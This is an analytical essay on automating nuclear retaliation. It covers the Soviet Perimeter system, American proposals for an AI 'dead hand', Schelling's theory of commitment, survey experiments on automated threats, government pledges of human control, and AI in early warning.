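The Soviet Union built a much less extreme system called Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West. It would fire the country's ordinary nuclear missiles if an attack had silenced the leadership. David Hoffman, who wrote a 2009 history of the subject, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear a decapitation strike in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe.

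They might worry because the ordinary Russian command system depends on three people. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) explains that only the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have the briefcases that send permission to use nuclear weapons. Missile command posts need a code from at least two of the three. The system therefore fails if an attack silences two of them, and Perimeter is the backup for that case.

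Fear of decapitation also made striking early more attractive. Viktor Surikov spent over 30 years building and testing Soviet missiles and related systems. In a 1993 interview with John Hines, he said that knowledgeable leaders did not trust their communications, launchers and missiles to survive an attack and respond effectively, so they preferred to strike before the Americans could (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Other Soviet witnesses denied that pre-emption was ever official doctrine.

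### From activation to launch

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gives the fullest early description of Perimeter, based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it. American officials corroborated key details. Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, later described its logic to *Wired*, and his account is fairly consistent with Blair's.

Perimeter is mostly dormant in peacetime. In a crisis, the General Staff activates it by sending a message to a radio bunker, which in 1993 was probably the one at Chekhov, 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that stop lower ranks from launching missiles on their own. The bunker cannot order a launch until it has this part.

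Once active, the system monitors sensors for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If it detects an attack on Soviet soil, it checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and 15 minutes to an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, since someone is presumably still alive to give orders. If the links have failed, the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker. Hoffman describes three officers in a deep, globe-shaped shelter who would have to decide whether to launch.

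If they went ahead, the station would send the launch order through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away. Rockets there, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order. According to Blair, the nuclear missiles, including those on trucks, would receive it directly and launch without any action by their local crews.

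The Soviet Union rehearsed this sequence on 13 November 1984. A command post in Leningrad sent the activating message to the radio station near Moscow, which ordered a communications rocket to launch from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, and the SS-18 flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, 40 minutes apart, but the test looked unremarkable.

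This design lets leaders put off the choice between failing safe and failing deadly. The arsenal fails safe while Perimeter is off, and leaders can make it fail deadly by switching Perimeter on when they think an attack is likely. But they have to be alive and in contact to do so, and an attack without warning could kill them first.

### Did anyone build a fully automatic version?

Four Soviet officials discussed the system with American researchers in the early 1990s. The witnesses agree about the command rockets but disagree about whether sensors could launch them without a final human decision.

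| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The military explored it, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped development |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile designer | His team designed it, but the high command rejected it |
| Vitalii Kataev | Communist Party adviser on the defence industry | Operational by the early 1980s, but for activation only in a crisis |
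| Varfolomei Korobushin | General who directed a General Staff research centre | It existed, for activation only in a crisis |

Surikov gave the most specific account. He told Hines that his design would have launched the command rockets when seismic, light and radiation sensors detected an attack and the leadership was dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines some months before Surikov's account that the system existed.

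Both men could be telling the truth if Korobushin meant the command rockets and the sensors, and Surikov meant the connection that would have let the sensors fire the rockets. Calling Perimeter "not completely automatic" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a person had to switch the system on, as Kataev said, or that a person also had to approve the launch at the end.

The dates give Surikov's account some support. Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and Hines inferred that he rejected the trigger after taking that post. Perimeter entered service in 1985 or 1986, so the high command could have dropped the trigger and deployed the rest of the system. Kataev's date of the early 1980s is harder to reconcile with a system that was still being tested in late 1984.

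None of this testimony is conclusive. Hines et al. admit that they sometimes had to let colleagues sit in on an interview, and the record of Surikov's interview is a summary from notes rather than a transcript. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) treat the question as open in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

On balance, the evidence favours a semi-automatic system. Danilevich and Surikov say that the high command rejected the automatic trigger, Yarynich describes a handover to officers, and Hoffman reports that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic design and thought it crazy. Even Blair's 1993 account, which stresses automation, includes a small team in the bunker to "carry out certain mechanical procedures", and by 2007 Blair was calling the system semi-automatic. It is unclear how much the team could decide. An officer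 ordered to complete a procedure when a light comes on has less freedom than one who must judge whether a war has begun, though either could refuse.

Even less is known about Perimeter today. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview in 2011 that it existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer in the same forces, said in 2018 that it was working and that Russia had improved it. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports that its central component uses artificial intelligence, but he considers the system's characteristics unknown. In 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev referred to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. This shows that Russian politicians find the system useful to mention, but it gives no information about what the system can do.

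### How automation can permit waiting

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made nuclear war by mistake less likely. A Soviet leader who saw missiles on a warning screen would otherwise have had a few minutes to choose between launching at once and perhaps losing the ability to retaliate. Perimeter let him activate the system and wait, because retaliation would follow a real attack even if he was dead. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and Perimeter would do nothing. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a Soviet engineer and military writer, said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

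A simple calculation shows how much Perimeter could raise the certainty a leader needs before launching on a warning. Suppose he thinks that launching on a false alarm and failing to retaliate after a real attack would be equally bad. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is real and *c* the chance that retaliation will fail if he waits for a real attack to land. Launching at once is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, while waiting leads to a failure to retaliate with probability *q* × *c*. He should therefore launch only if *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 80 per cent, he should launch once he is about 56 per cent sure that the warning is real. If Perimeter cuts *c* to 10 per cent, he should wait unless he is about 91 per cent sure. A leader who thought it worse to start a nuclear war by mistake would need more certainty in both cases.

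The argument is sound, but it depends on the leader trusting the machine. Soviet forces also kept the option of launching on warning after Perimeter entered service, and no public record shows a leader choosing to wait because of the system.

### What could set it off by mistake

Once a leader activates the system, part of the risk lies in the system's assessment rather than the leader's judgement. In 1993 Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch could not be known but was clearly higher in a crisis. Leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis, when power cuts, jamming and damaged cables are also most likely to break its links with the General Staff.

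Requiring both explosions and lost contact is a safeguard, since a broken cable alone should not lead to a launch. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a War on the Rocks article, leaves out the requirement for explosions and describes a system that treats lost contact as proof of an American strike. Such a system would be far more dangerous than the one Blair and Yarynich describe.

But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow could satisfy both conditions, whether it came from an American missile, a terrorist's bomb or an accident with a Russian weapon. The sensors can detect the explosion but not who caused it. If Blair's description is right, Perimeter would also respond to a small attack with the same massive salvo as to a large one. President Johnson's advisers found a similar fault in their own commanders' instructions in 1968, which they could correct by rewriting a document.

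The main reason to prefer a semi-automatic system to a fully automatic one is that the officers in the bunker might refuse to launch. This check is weakened by their lack of independent information. If they heard nothing from the leadership and their instruments showed explosions, they would have to rely largely on the system's own readings to judge whether it was right. They could also refuse to launch after a real attack.

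### A secret system deters nobody

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine, but an American general sends his bombers to attack before the Soviets announce it, so the machine deters nobody. The historian P. D. Smith, in *the dead hand* (2009), finds Perimeter's workings strikingly similar to those of the film's machine. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret. Blair gave the first detailed public account nearly two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and official confirmation came 18 years later.

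As a deterrent, Perimeter therefore had the same weakness as Eisenhower's secret instructions. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, write that once the United States learned of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. They don't say when this happened, and Soviet leaders, who were trying to keep the system secret, could hardly have planned on its discovery.

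The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to calm the Soviet leadership, because a leader who knows about the system can wait out a doubtful warning even if the enemy does not know it exists. Secrecy may also have protected the system, since an enemy who knew where its bunkers and antennas were could attack them first. But a government could announce that such a system exists without revealing where it is.

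### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther, a specialist in deterrence, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, proposed in August 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on artificial intelligence. They were concerned about what they called attack-time compression. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Intercontinental missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, might cut it to six, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning.

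They considered three other responses. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could put its own missiles close to its rivals, to frighten them into arms control. They saw serious drawbacks in each. The first, for example, meant accepting many American deaths before any response. But automatic retaliation would not save those people either, since it does not stop missiles already in flight.

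Under the fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose a fitting response from the approved list, and direct the forces to carry it out. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described this as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than that suggests, conceding that artificial intelligence had failed in many ways and that a system could not learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way a program learns the board game Go.

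The proposed American system would automate launch on warning, which weakens the case for it, because the best argument for Perimeter is that it lets leaders avoid launching on warning. As described, Perimeter responds only after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, so it gives leaders a reason not to act on warning alone. The American system would assess incoming missiles and could respond before any had landed.

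### Why critics doubt the need

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied the next month in *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019). He argues that Russia's new weapons had not changed the strategic balance. The Avangard glider flies a less predictable path than an ordinary ballistic missile but takes longer over a long distance, which gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could hit ports, but not the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines do threaten Washington, as they have for decades. Vladimir Putin had said openly that the new weapons were meant to get past American missile defences, which is a different purpose from killing the president before he can act.

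The United States always has missile submarines at sea, and a strike on Washington would leave them intact. Their crews could wait hours for an order. Speed matters mainly for land-based missiles and for bombers on the ground, which an attack could destroy. O'Brien recommends mobile command posts, duplicate communications, letters of last resort on submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. These measures address the problem of decapitation without a machine that could start a war, though they would not guarantee that a lawful decision-maker survived.

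He also doubts that a machine would have adequate information. An enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war, and early fighting could destroy satellites and communication links that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A Go program, by contrast, always has the exact position of every stone. O'Brien added that automated systems struggled even with unambiguous data. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2019, but better software still cannot recover data that a destroyed sensor never sent.

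O'Brien does want artificial intelligence to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a warhead storage site in the Arctic and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. If software had connected them in time, American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, could have learned that nuclear warheads might already be there.

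### The restatement five years later

Lowther and McGiffin repeated their proposal in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president which of these responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would select the matching response and authorise it itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary so.

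Announcing the switch would solve the problem of secrecy if the adversary believed the announcement. The manual mode also has merits. Lowther and McGiffin write that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would have less than ten minutes to make a decision they had never practised. But a president could rehearse the decision and record his preferences without a system that can launch by itself.

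To prevent errors, several differently designed algorithms would check the data at each stage and call in a person if they disagreed. This is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but it limits what the automatic mode can do. If three independent algorithms each recognised a real attack 95 per cent of the time, all three would recognise it only 86 per cent of the time. In about one real attack in seven, the decision would go back to a person, who would then have even less time. The algorithms might also agree because they were all reading the same misleading data. Three programs reading the radar data from the false Tampa alarm of 1962 could all have reported an attack.

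Lowther and McGiffin are reassured that none of about three dozen American nuclear accidents caused a nuclear detonation, and they credit the weapons' redundant safety features. But the last safeguard at Goldsboro worked because nobody had set the switch to arm the bomb. A president who chose automatic mode would already have taken the equivalent step.

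## Do automated nuclear threats persuade an opponent?

A president who announced that retaliation was now automatic would be trying to influence an enemy. An aggressor could also invade a neighbour and threaten automatic nuclear strikes on anyone who came to the neighbour's aid. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described two ways to make such threats persuasive. A government can make itself unable to retreat, even if it wants to, or it can create a risk of war that it does not fully control but that the opponent can end by giving in.

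### Binding oneself

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would also be disastrous for the country that made them. Once a threat has failed, that country usually gains nothing by starting a nuclear war, and its opponent knows this. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others expect a government to carry out even when doing so has become harmful to it. Schelling's example was the American troops in Europe, whose acknowledged purpose was to convince Soviet leaders that a war there would involve the United States whether it liked it or not.

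Strategists often explain commitment with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs below are hypothetical, and driver A's are listed first.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If driver B is certain that driver A will not swerve, B loses 1 by swerving and 100 by driving on, so B swerves. A can create that certainty by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A government can create similar certainty with a computer that launches missiles under preset conditions, because the computer does not assess whether launching still makes sense.

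B has to see A throw out the steering wheel. If A does it secretly, B may drive on, hoping that A will swerve, and they will crash. Perimeter had this weakness as a deterrent while the Soviet Union kept it secret. A also has to act first, because if B's wheel is already gone, A can only swerve or crash. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can prevent the collision.

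B can have reason to swerve without being certain that A will drive on. If *p* is the chance that A will drive on, B's expected payoff is −*p* from swerving and 1 − 101*p* from driving on, so B should swerve once *p* exceeds 1 per cent. If the payoff from a crash were −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent. A nuclear threat can therefore be effective even if the opponent doubts it.

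Even a visible commitment can fail. Schelling points out that the threatener may misjudge what the opponent wants, or the opponent may be unable to comply or may already have made its own commitment. The threatener's commitment then guarantees the outcome both sides wanted to avoid.

Schelling's model shows how reliable a threat must be to justify this risk. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the opponent complies, gets nothing if it makes no threat, and loses *Y* if it must carry out the threat. If the threat fails with probability *P*, a firm commitment is worth (1 − *P*) − *PY* on average, which is positive only if *P* is below 1/(1 + *Y*). If nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad as the prize is good, the threat must fail less than about once in 1,000 times.

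### Leaving something to chance

Schelling called his other kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance". It does not require anyone to be willing, or even bound, to start a war. One person in a rowing boat tells another to row or he will tip the boat over and drown them both. The other does not believe him. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it may capsize whether he wants it to or not, so the other has a reason to row.

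Schelling's purest example of an automated threat is a black box containing a roulette wheel, which spins once a day and has a known chance of starting a total war. The owner shows the enemy that nobody can stop the box until the enemy meets certain demands. The owner never has to decide to start a war. Schelling thought a more automatic box might be less risky, because the enemy would have less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve.

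Real crises carry a risk of unintended war even without a device built to create it. Schelling lists accidents, false alarms, mechanical failure, panic, madness and mischief as ways a war might start against the wishes of both governments. Engineers and commanders normally try to prevent these failures of the never requirement. In brinkmanship, a government deliberately creates a shared risk of war and uses the possibility of such failures to put pressure on its opponent. It therefore has a reason to accept, at least for a time, a command system that is less safe than it could be.

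The risk has to be small because the box might go off before the enemy has time to comply, and the danger accumulates over time. A 1 per cent chance of war each week becomes about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year.

Schelling's model can also show how small a chance of war the threat should carry. Let *π* be the chance of war if the opponent defies the threat, and suppose that the chance of accidental war, even with an opponent willing to comply, is a fixed fraction *a* of *π*. An opponent who gains 1 from defiance without war, and loses *X* in a war, complies if *π* is greater than 1/(1 + *X*). If the threatener loses *Y* in a war, the threat is worth making only if *π* is less than 1/[*a*(1 + *Y*)]. If *X* and *Y* are both 99 and *a* is one-tenth, *π* has to lie between 1 and 10 per cent, and the best choice is just above 1 per cent. Threatening certain war would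 carry a 10 per cent chance of accidental war and be much worse than making no threat.

The risk of an accident puts pressure on an opponent only if giving in reduces that risk. Schelling's box meets this condition because it stops when the opponent complies. A faulty warning system that might launch missiles on any day, whatever the opponent did, would frighten the opponent but give it no reason to make concessions.

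### The Estonia experiments

No government is known to have used an automated nuclear system to coerce another, so the direct evidence comes from surveys. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) reported three experiments in Britain. They had registered in advance their hypotheses that automation would make a threat more credible, meaning that people would think nuclear use more likely, and more effective, meaning that people would be more willing to back down. The published journal version, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), kept the three experiments but moved one of the comparisons to an appendix.

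The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended five years earlier, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Respondents considered up to three versions of Putin's threat.

- In the ambiguous version, he warns NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, and says that Russia could detect such an attack. He does not mention using nuclear weapons.
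- In the explicit version, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. He would make the final decision himself.
- In the automated version, he makes the same explicit threat but announces that artificial intelligence will launch the weapon if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. A computer would make the final decision.

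In the last two versions, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the system was on. This mainly tests the effect of binding oneself, since a NATO attack would trigger the launch. But respondents also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back, which is relevant to Schelling's other kind of threat.

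The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. All read the ambiguous threat first, then about half read the explicit version and half the automated one. After the ambiguous threat, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat, whether automated or not. Support for using missiles or strike aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit wording may not have caused all of this change, because the ambiguous threat always came first and had no confirmation from intelligence.

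Schwartz and Horowitz randomly assigned people to the explicit and automated versions, which makes the comparison between these two more reliable. Automation raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points, and the estimated chance of mistaken use by just over 13 points. In the automated group, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent in the explicit group.

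Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia, keener on military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant differences. The explicit nuclear threat may already have pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

In February 2024 they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people but removed the sentences saying that a computer or Putin would make the final decision, because a human might be able to override a real system. Automation again raised the perceived chances of deliberate and mistaken use. Its effect on willingness to back down was in the expected direction but no longer statistically significant. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, reports an effect on credibility of over 13 points among more than 1,000 British citizens.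 This appears to be the result of the second experiment.

### The Members of Parliament

For the third experiment, in October 2024, the polling company YouGov recruited 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because the sample was so small, Schwartz and Horowitz had every MP read all three threats, with the explicit and automated versions in random order.

| | Ambiguous | Explicit | Automated | Estimated effect of automation |
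|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% | 0.56 points, not significant |
| Opposition to defying the threat (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.18 |
| Chance of mistaken use if NATO holds back | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% | 1.61 points, not significant |

Automation hardly changed how likely MPs thought nuclear use was, but it made them slightly less willing to defy Putin. Their willingness fell by 0.18, or 3 per cent of the scale's range. When Schwartz and Horowitz instead counted the MPs who supported defying him, the share was about nine percentage points lower for the automated threat, a difference of roughly ten people.

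The statistical evidence for even this small effect is moderate. The 2025 paper reports a probability of about 4 per cent that chance alone would produce a difference of at least 0.18 in the predicted direction. Counting differences in both directions would roughly double that to 8 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. A one-directional test is defensible because Schwartz and Horowitz had registered their prediction. The nine-point difference has stronger statistical support, but reducing a seven-point scale to two categories can make a small shift look large.

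The MPs' answers also do not fully fit the theory that automation makes people back down by making them think nuclear use is more likely. The MPs did not think it was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates because the technology was new, or found it easier to justify backing down when they could point voters to an unprecedented machine.

The argument from uncertainty works only if MPs particularly dislike unknown odds. Otherwise, a driver in the game of chicken who thinks there is a 39 per cent chance of a crash has the same reason to swerve whether that figure is a firm estimate or a vague one. Schwartz and Horowitz compare their reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should avoid even a small chance of an infinite loss, but that would also be a reason to give in to the human-controlled threat.

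The MPs may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since they saw the versions together. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a study in which telling people a survey's purpose had little effect on the results. The MPs' answers are still difficult to compare with those of the public, who each saw only one of the two nuclear threats. MPs may also understand deterrence better than the public, though few are nuclear experts.

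### Was backing down any safer?

An opponent deciding whether to give in should compare the risk of nuclear use after defiance with the risk after retreat. In the first experiment, automation raised both by about the same amount. Among the MPs, defiance added 12.2 points to the risk under the human-controlled threat (38.5 minus 26.3) and 10.9 points under the automated one (39.1 minus 28.2). The difference between these two increases is small enough to be due to chance.

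On these figures, automation made Britain's situation look more dangerous to the public without making retreat any more useful. Respondents may have assumed that Putin would switch the system off once NATO gave in, which would make retreat more attractive than it appears here. If they did not assume this, those who became more willing to back down were probably reacting to a general fear of the automated system. A government with time to analyse the choice might respond differently.

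### Would anyone believe the machine was on?

The intelligence confirmation removed one of the hardest problems a leader would face in practice, which is convincing opponents that the automated system exists. If a leader would gain from having such a system, they could gain almost as much by pretending to have one. Opponents would expect bluffs like this, and they know that leaders dislike giving up control of nuclear weapons.

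If a target thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the system was on, and otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one, the 12.3-point effect on the public would shrink to about 3 points. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a doubtful claim might cause enough concern to make retreat more attractive. They think the claim would be more believable coming from a leader losing a war or an autocrat known to distrust his army.

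Showing that an automated launch system exists could weaken it. Schelling noted that evidence of a commitment or a weapon may also help an enemy defeat it. A state that published its launch program, for instance, would let its opponent look for ways to trick or disable the system. A public test would reveal less, but it would not prove that the system was on during a particular crisis.

### The incentive to automate

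The experiments measured attitudes towards an imaginary crisis, in which respondents risked nothing and could not respond to Putin's threat. A real British government would consult its allies, and might try to blind Russia's warning systems or announce in advance that it would ignore such threats. The announcement could discourage Putin from automating his threat, but if he had already done so, both sides would have committed themselves to not backing down. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments.

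Despite these limits, the results give some support to the idea that automation can add to the pressure of a nuclear threat. This matters because many scholars doubt that nuclear threats work for anything except self-defence. They point to the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and India refused to accept the result despite Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. But a modest increase in pressure is a weak reason to give up control of a launch.

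Between 42 and 47 per cent of the public in the first experiment still supported using missiles or strike aircraft after an explicit or automated threat. These figures don't measure the probability that NATO would attack, but if that probability were even 10 per cent, it would be about a hundred times the limit in Schelling's model for a leader who thought nuclear war 1,000 times as bad as the prize was good. If a threat failed, a leader could still choose to do nothing, unless they had really handed the final decision to a machine.

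The calculation changes for a leader who expects to lose power or be killed if a war goes badly. If he saw nuclear war as only twice as bad as winning was good, he could accept a threat that failed up to one time in three. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise expect states to be most tempted to automate when they are losing on the battlefield or fear decapitation. They recommend that nuclear states make their forces better able to survive an attack and that governments sign a treaty against automated launch, though they admit that compliance might be impossible to verify.

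For most other leaders, the experiments suggest a stronger incentive to claim that they have automated their weapons than to actually automate them. A successful bluff would produce the same fear without the risk of a faulty sensor starting a war. But bluffing would also make later claims harder to believe, including true ones, and an opponent who ignored a real system because of earlier bluffs would set it off.

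## What does AI in nuclear command change if humans keep the launch decision?

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said publicly that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, though none has done so in a treaty. But a president who alone can order a launch may still rely on software to determine whether an attack is under way and how he could respond. AI could therefore cause mistaken use, or help prevent it, without having authority over a weapon.

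### What governments have promised

The promises are recent. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former White House official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department officials found the idea weird, he says. He thinks a sentence on the subject got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, partly because those officials had more pressing concerns.

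The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects most of the official statements on keeping a human in the loop. They differ mainly in which steps a person must control.

| Statement | What people must control | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
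| US–China statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, advice and the execution of orders |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | The information behind those decisions |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | NC3 systems as a whole | Any binding duty or inspection |
| Russian report to the 2026 NPT conference | A "decisive" human role in the nuclear field | Any mention of AI |

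The three Western governments submitted their 2022 paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its wording is broad, because "informing" a decision can include warning and intelligence. But a person who glances at a computer's conclusion and passes it on might count as involved. In its NPT report of May 2026, the United States promised a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, but left out the 2022 paper's words "all actions critical to". The omission may only be for brevity, but one person somewhere in the process could satisfy the shorter version.

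The US–China statement is much narrower. A computer could detect an attack, judge the enemy's intentions and recommend a response without breaching the statement. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, since the two governments had only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting.

Section 1638 of the *FY2025 NDAA* makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders. It protects the steps after a president's decision much better than the steps before the decision, and it includes no penalty or reporting requirement. In the same section, Congress endorsed using AI to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient.

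The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) makes the broadest demand, calling for human control and oversight of all NC3 systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out launch decisions by AI, but leaves reporting on those policies voluntary. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China abstained.

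The three Western states thus rejected a demand that resembled their own policy. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had also opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, warning that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". It may have opposed the nuclear resolution for a similar reason.

Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it considered human control over AI-enabled weapons an important constraint. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. Russia's 2026 NPT report says that decisive human involvement remains constant "against the backdrop of technological progress". The newsletter article *Messages from Moscow* (2026) welcomes this as apparently the first Russian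 statement of its kind. But Russia could still rely on Perimeter, the Soviet-built backup for retaliation, without contradicting this statement if the officers in Perimeter's bunker count as decisive human involvement.

Outsiders have no reliable way to check these promises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that states may be unable to verify human control of each other's weapons. A satellite can photograph a silo but not the software in a command post. Even an inspector who saw an officer at a console would not know how much the officer relied on the machine, or whether the software would be changed the next day.

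In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear states on putting the principle of human control into practice. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* later relayed a newspaper report that the three countries were seeking an agreement around a November summit in Shenzhen. This is second-hand evidence from a weak source, and it does not show that they reached an agreement.

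### Warning

There is little public evidence of AI in nuclear operations. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp (2026) told War on the Rocks that AI and nuclear stability, which they had written about two years earlier, was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Yet *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress that March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. Both statements can be true, because the command does much more than send launch orders, and the only use of AI its commander mentioned was analyzing "vast data streams".

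AI could do most to prevent mistaken use of nuclear weapons by improving early warning. American systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman was developing software in 2024 that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans to combine data from satellites, radar and other sources. Neither project shows that such software is in service. Agahi also describes possible uses, such as comparing a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or recognising a faulty sensor from its unusual readings.

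A filter that removes false tracks can also remove real ones, which would harm the always requirement. If it wrongly discards one real missile in 100 and its mistakes are independent, it will almost never miss all of an attack by 100 missiles, but it will miss a single missile aimed at the capital once in 100 times. If an enemy uses a type of missile that is new to the software, the filter might discard all 100. Operators can set the filter to discard fewer tracks, but more false alarms will then get through.

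A machine's high-confidence output can also be wrong for a reason its designers did not consider. On 5 October 1960, a new radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. It had detected the rising moon, according to RTVI's *American Think Tank*, a Russian-language summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando.

The same article recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a warning of five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. He was right about the alarm, but a decapitation attack might begin with only a few missiles, so an officer who reasoned the same way during a real attack could prevent retaliation.

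### Intelligence, planning and communications

The United States used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets during the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi cites the bombing of a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of trusting such assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. In nuclear operations, such analysis could help meet the never requirement by showing that a worrying troop movement was routine, but it could also undermine that requirement by turning scattered, harmless facts into a convincing picture of an attack.

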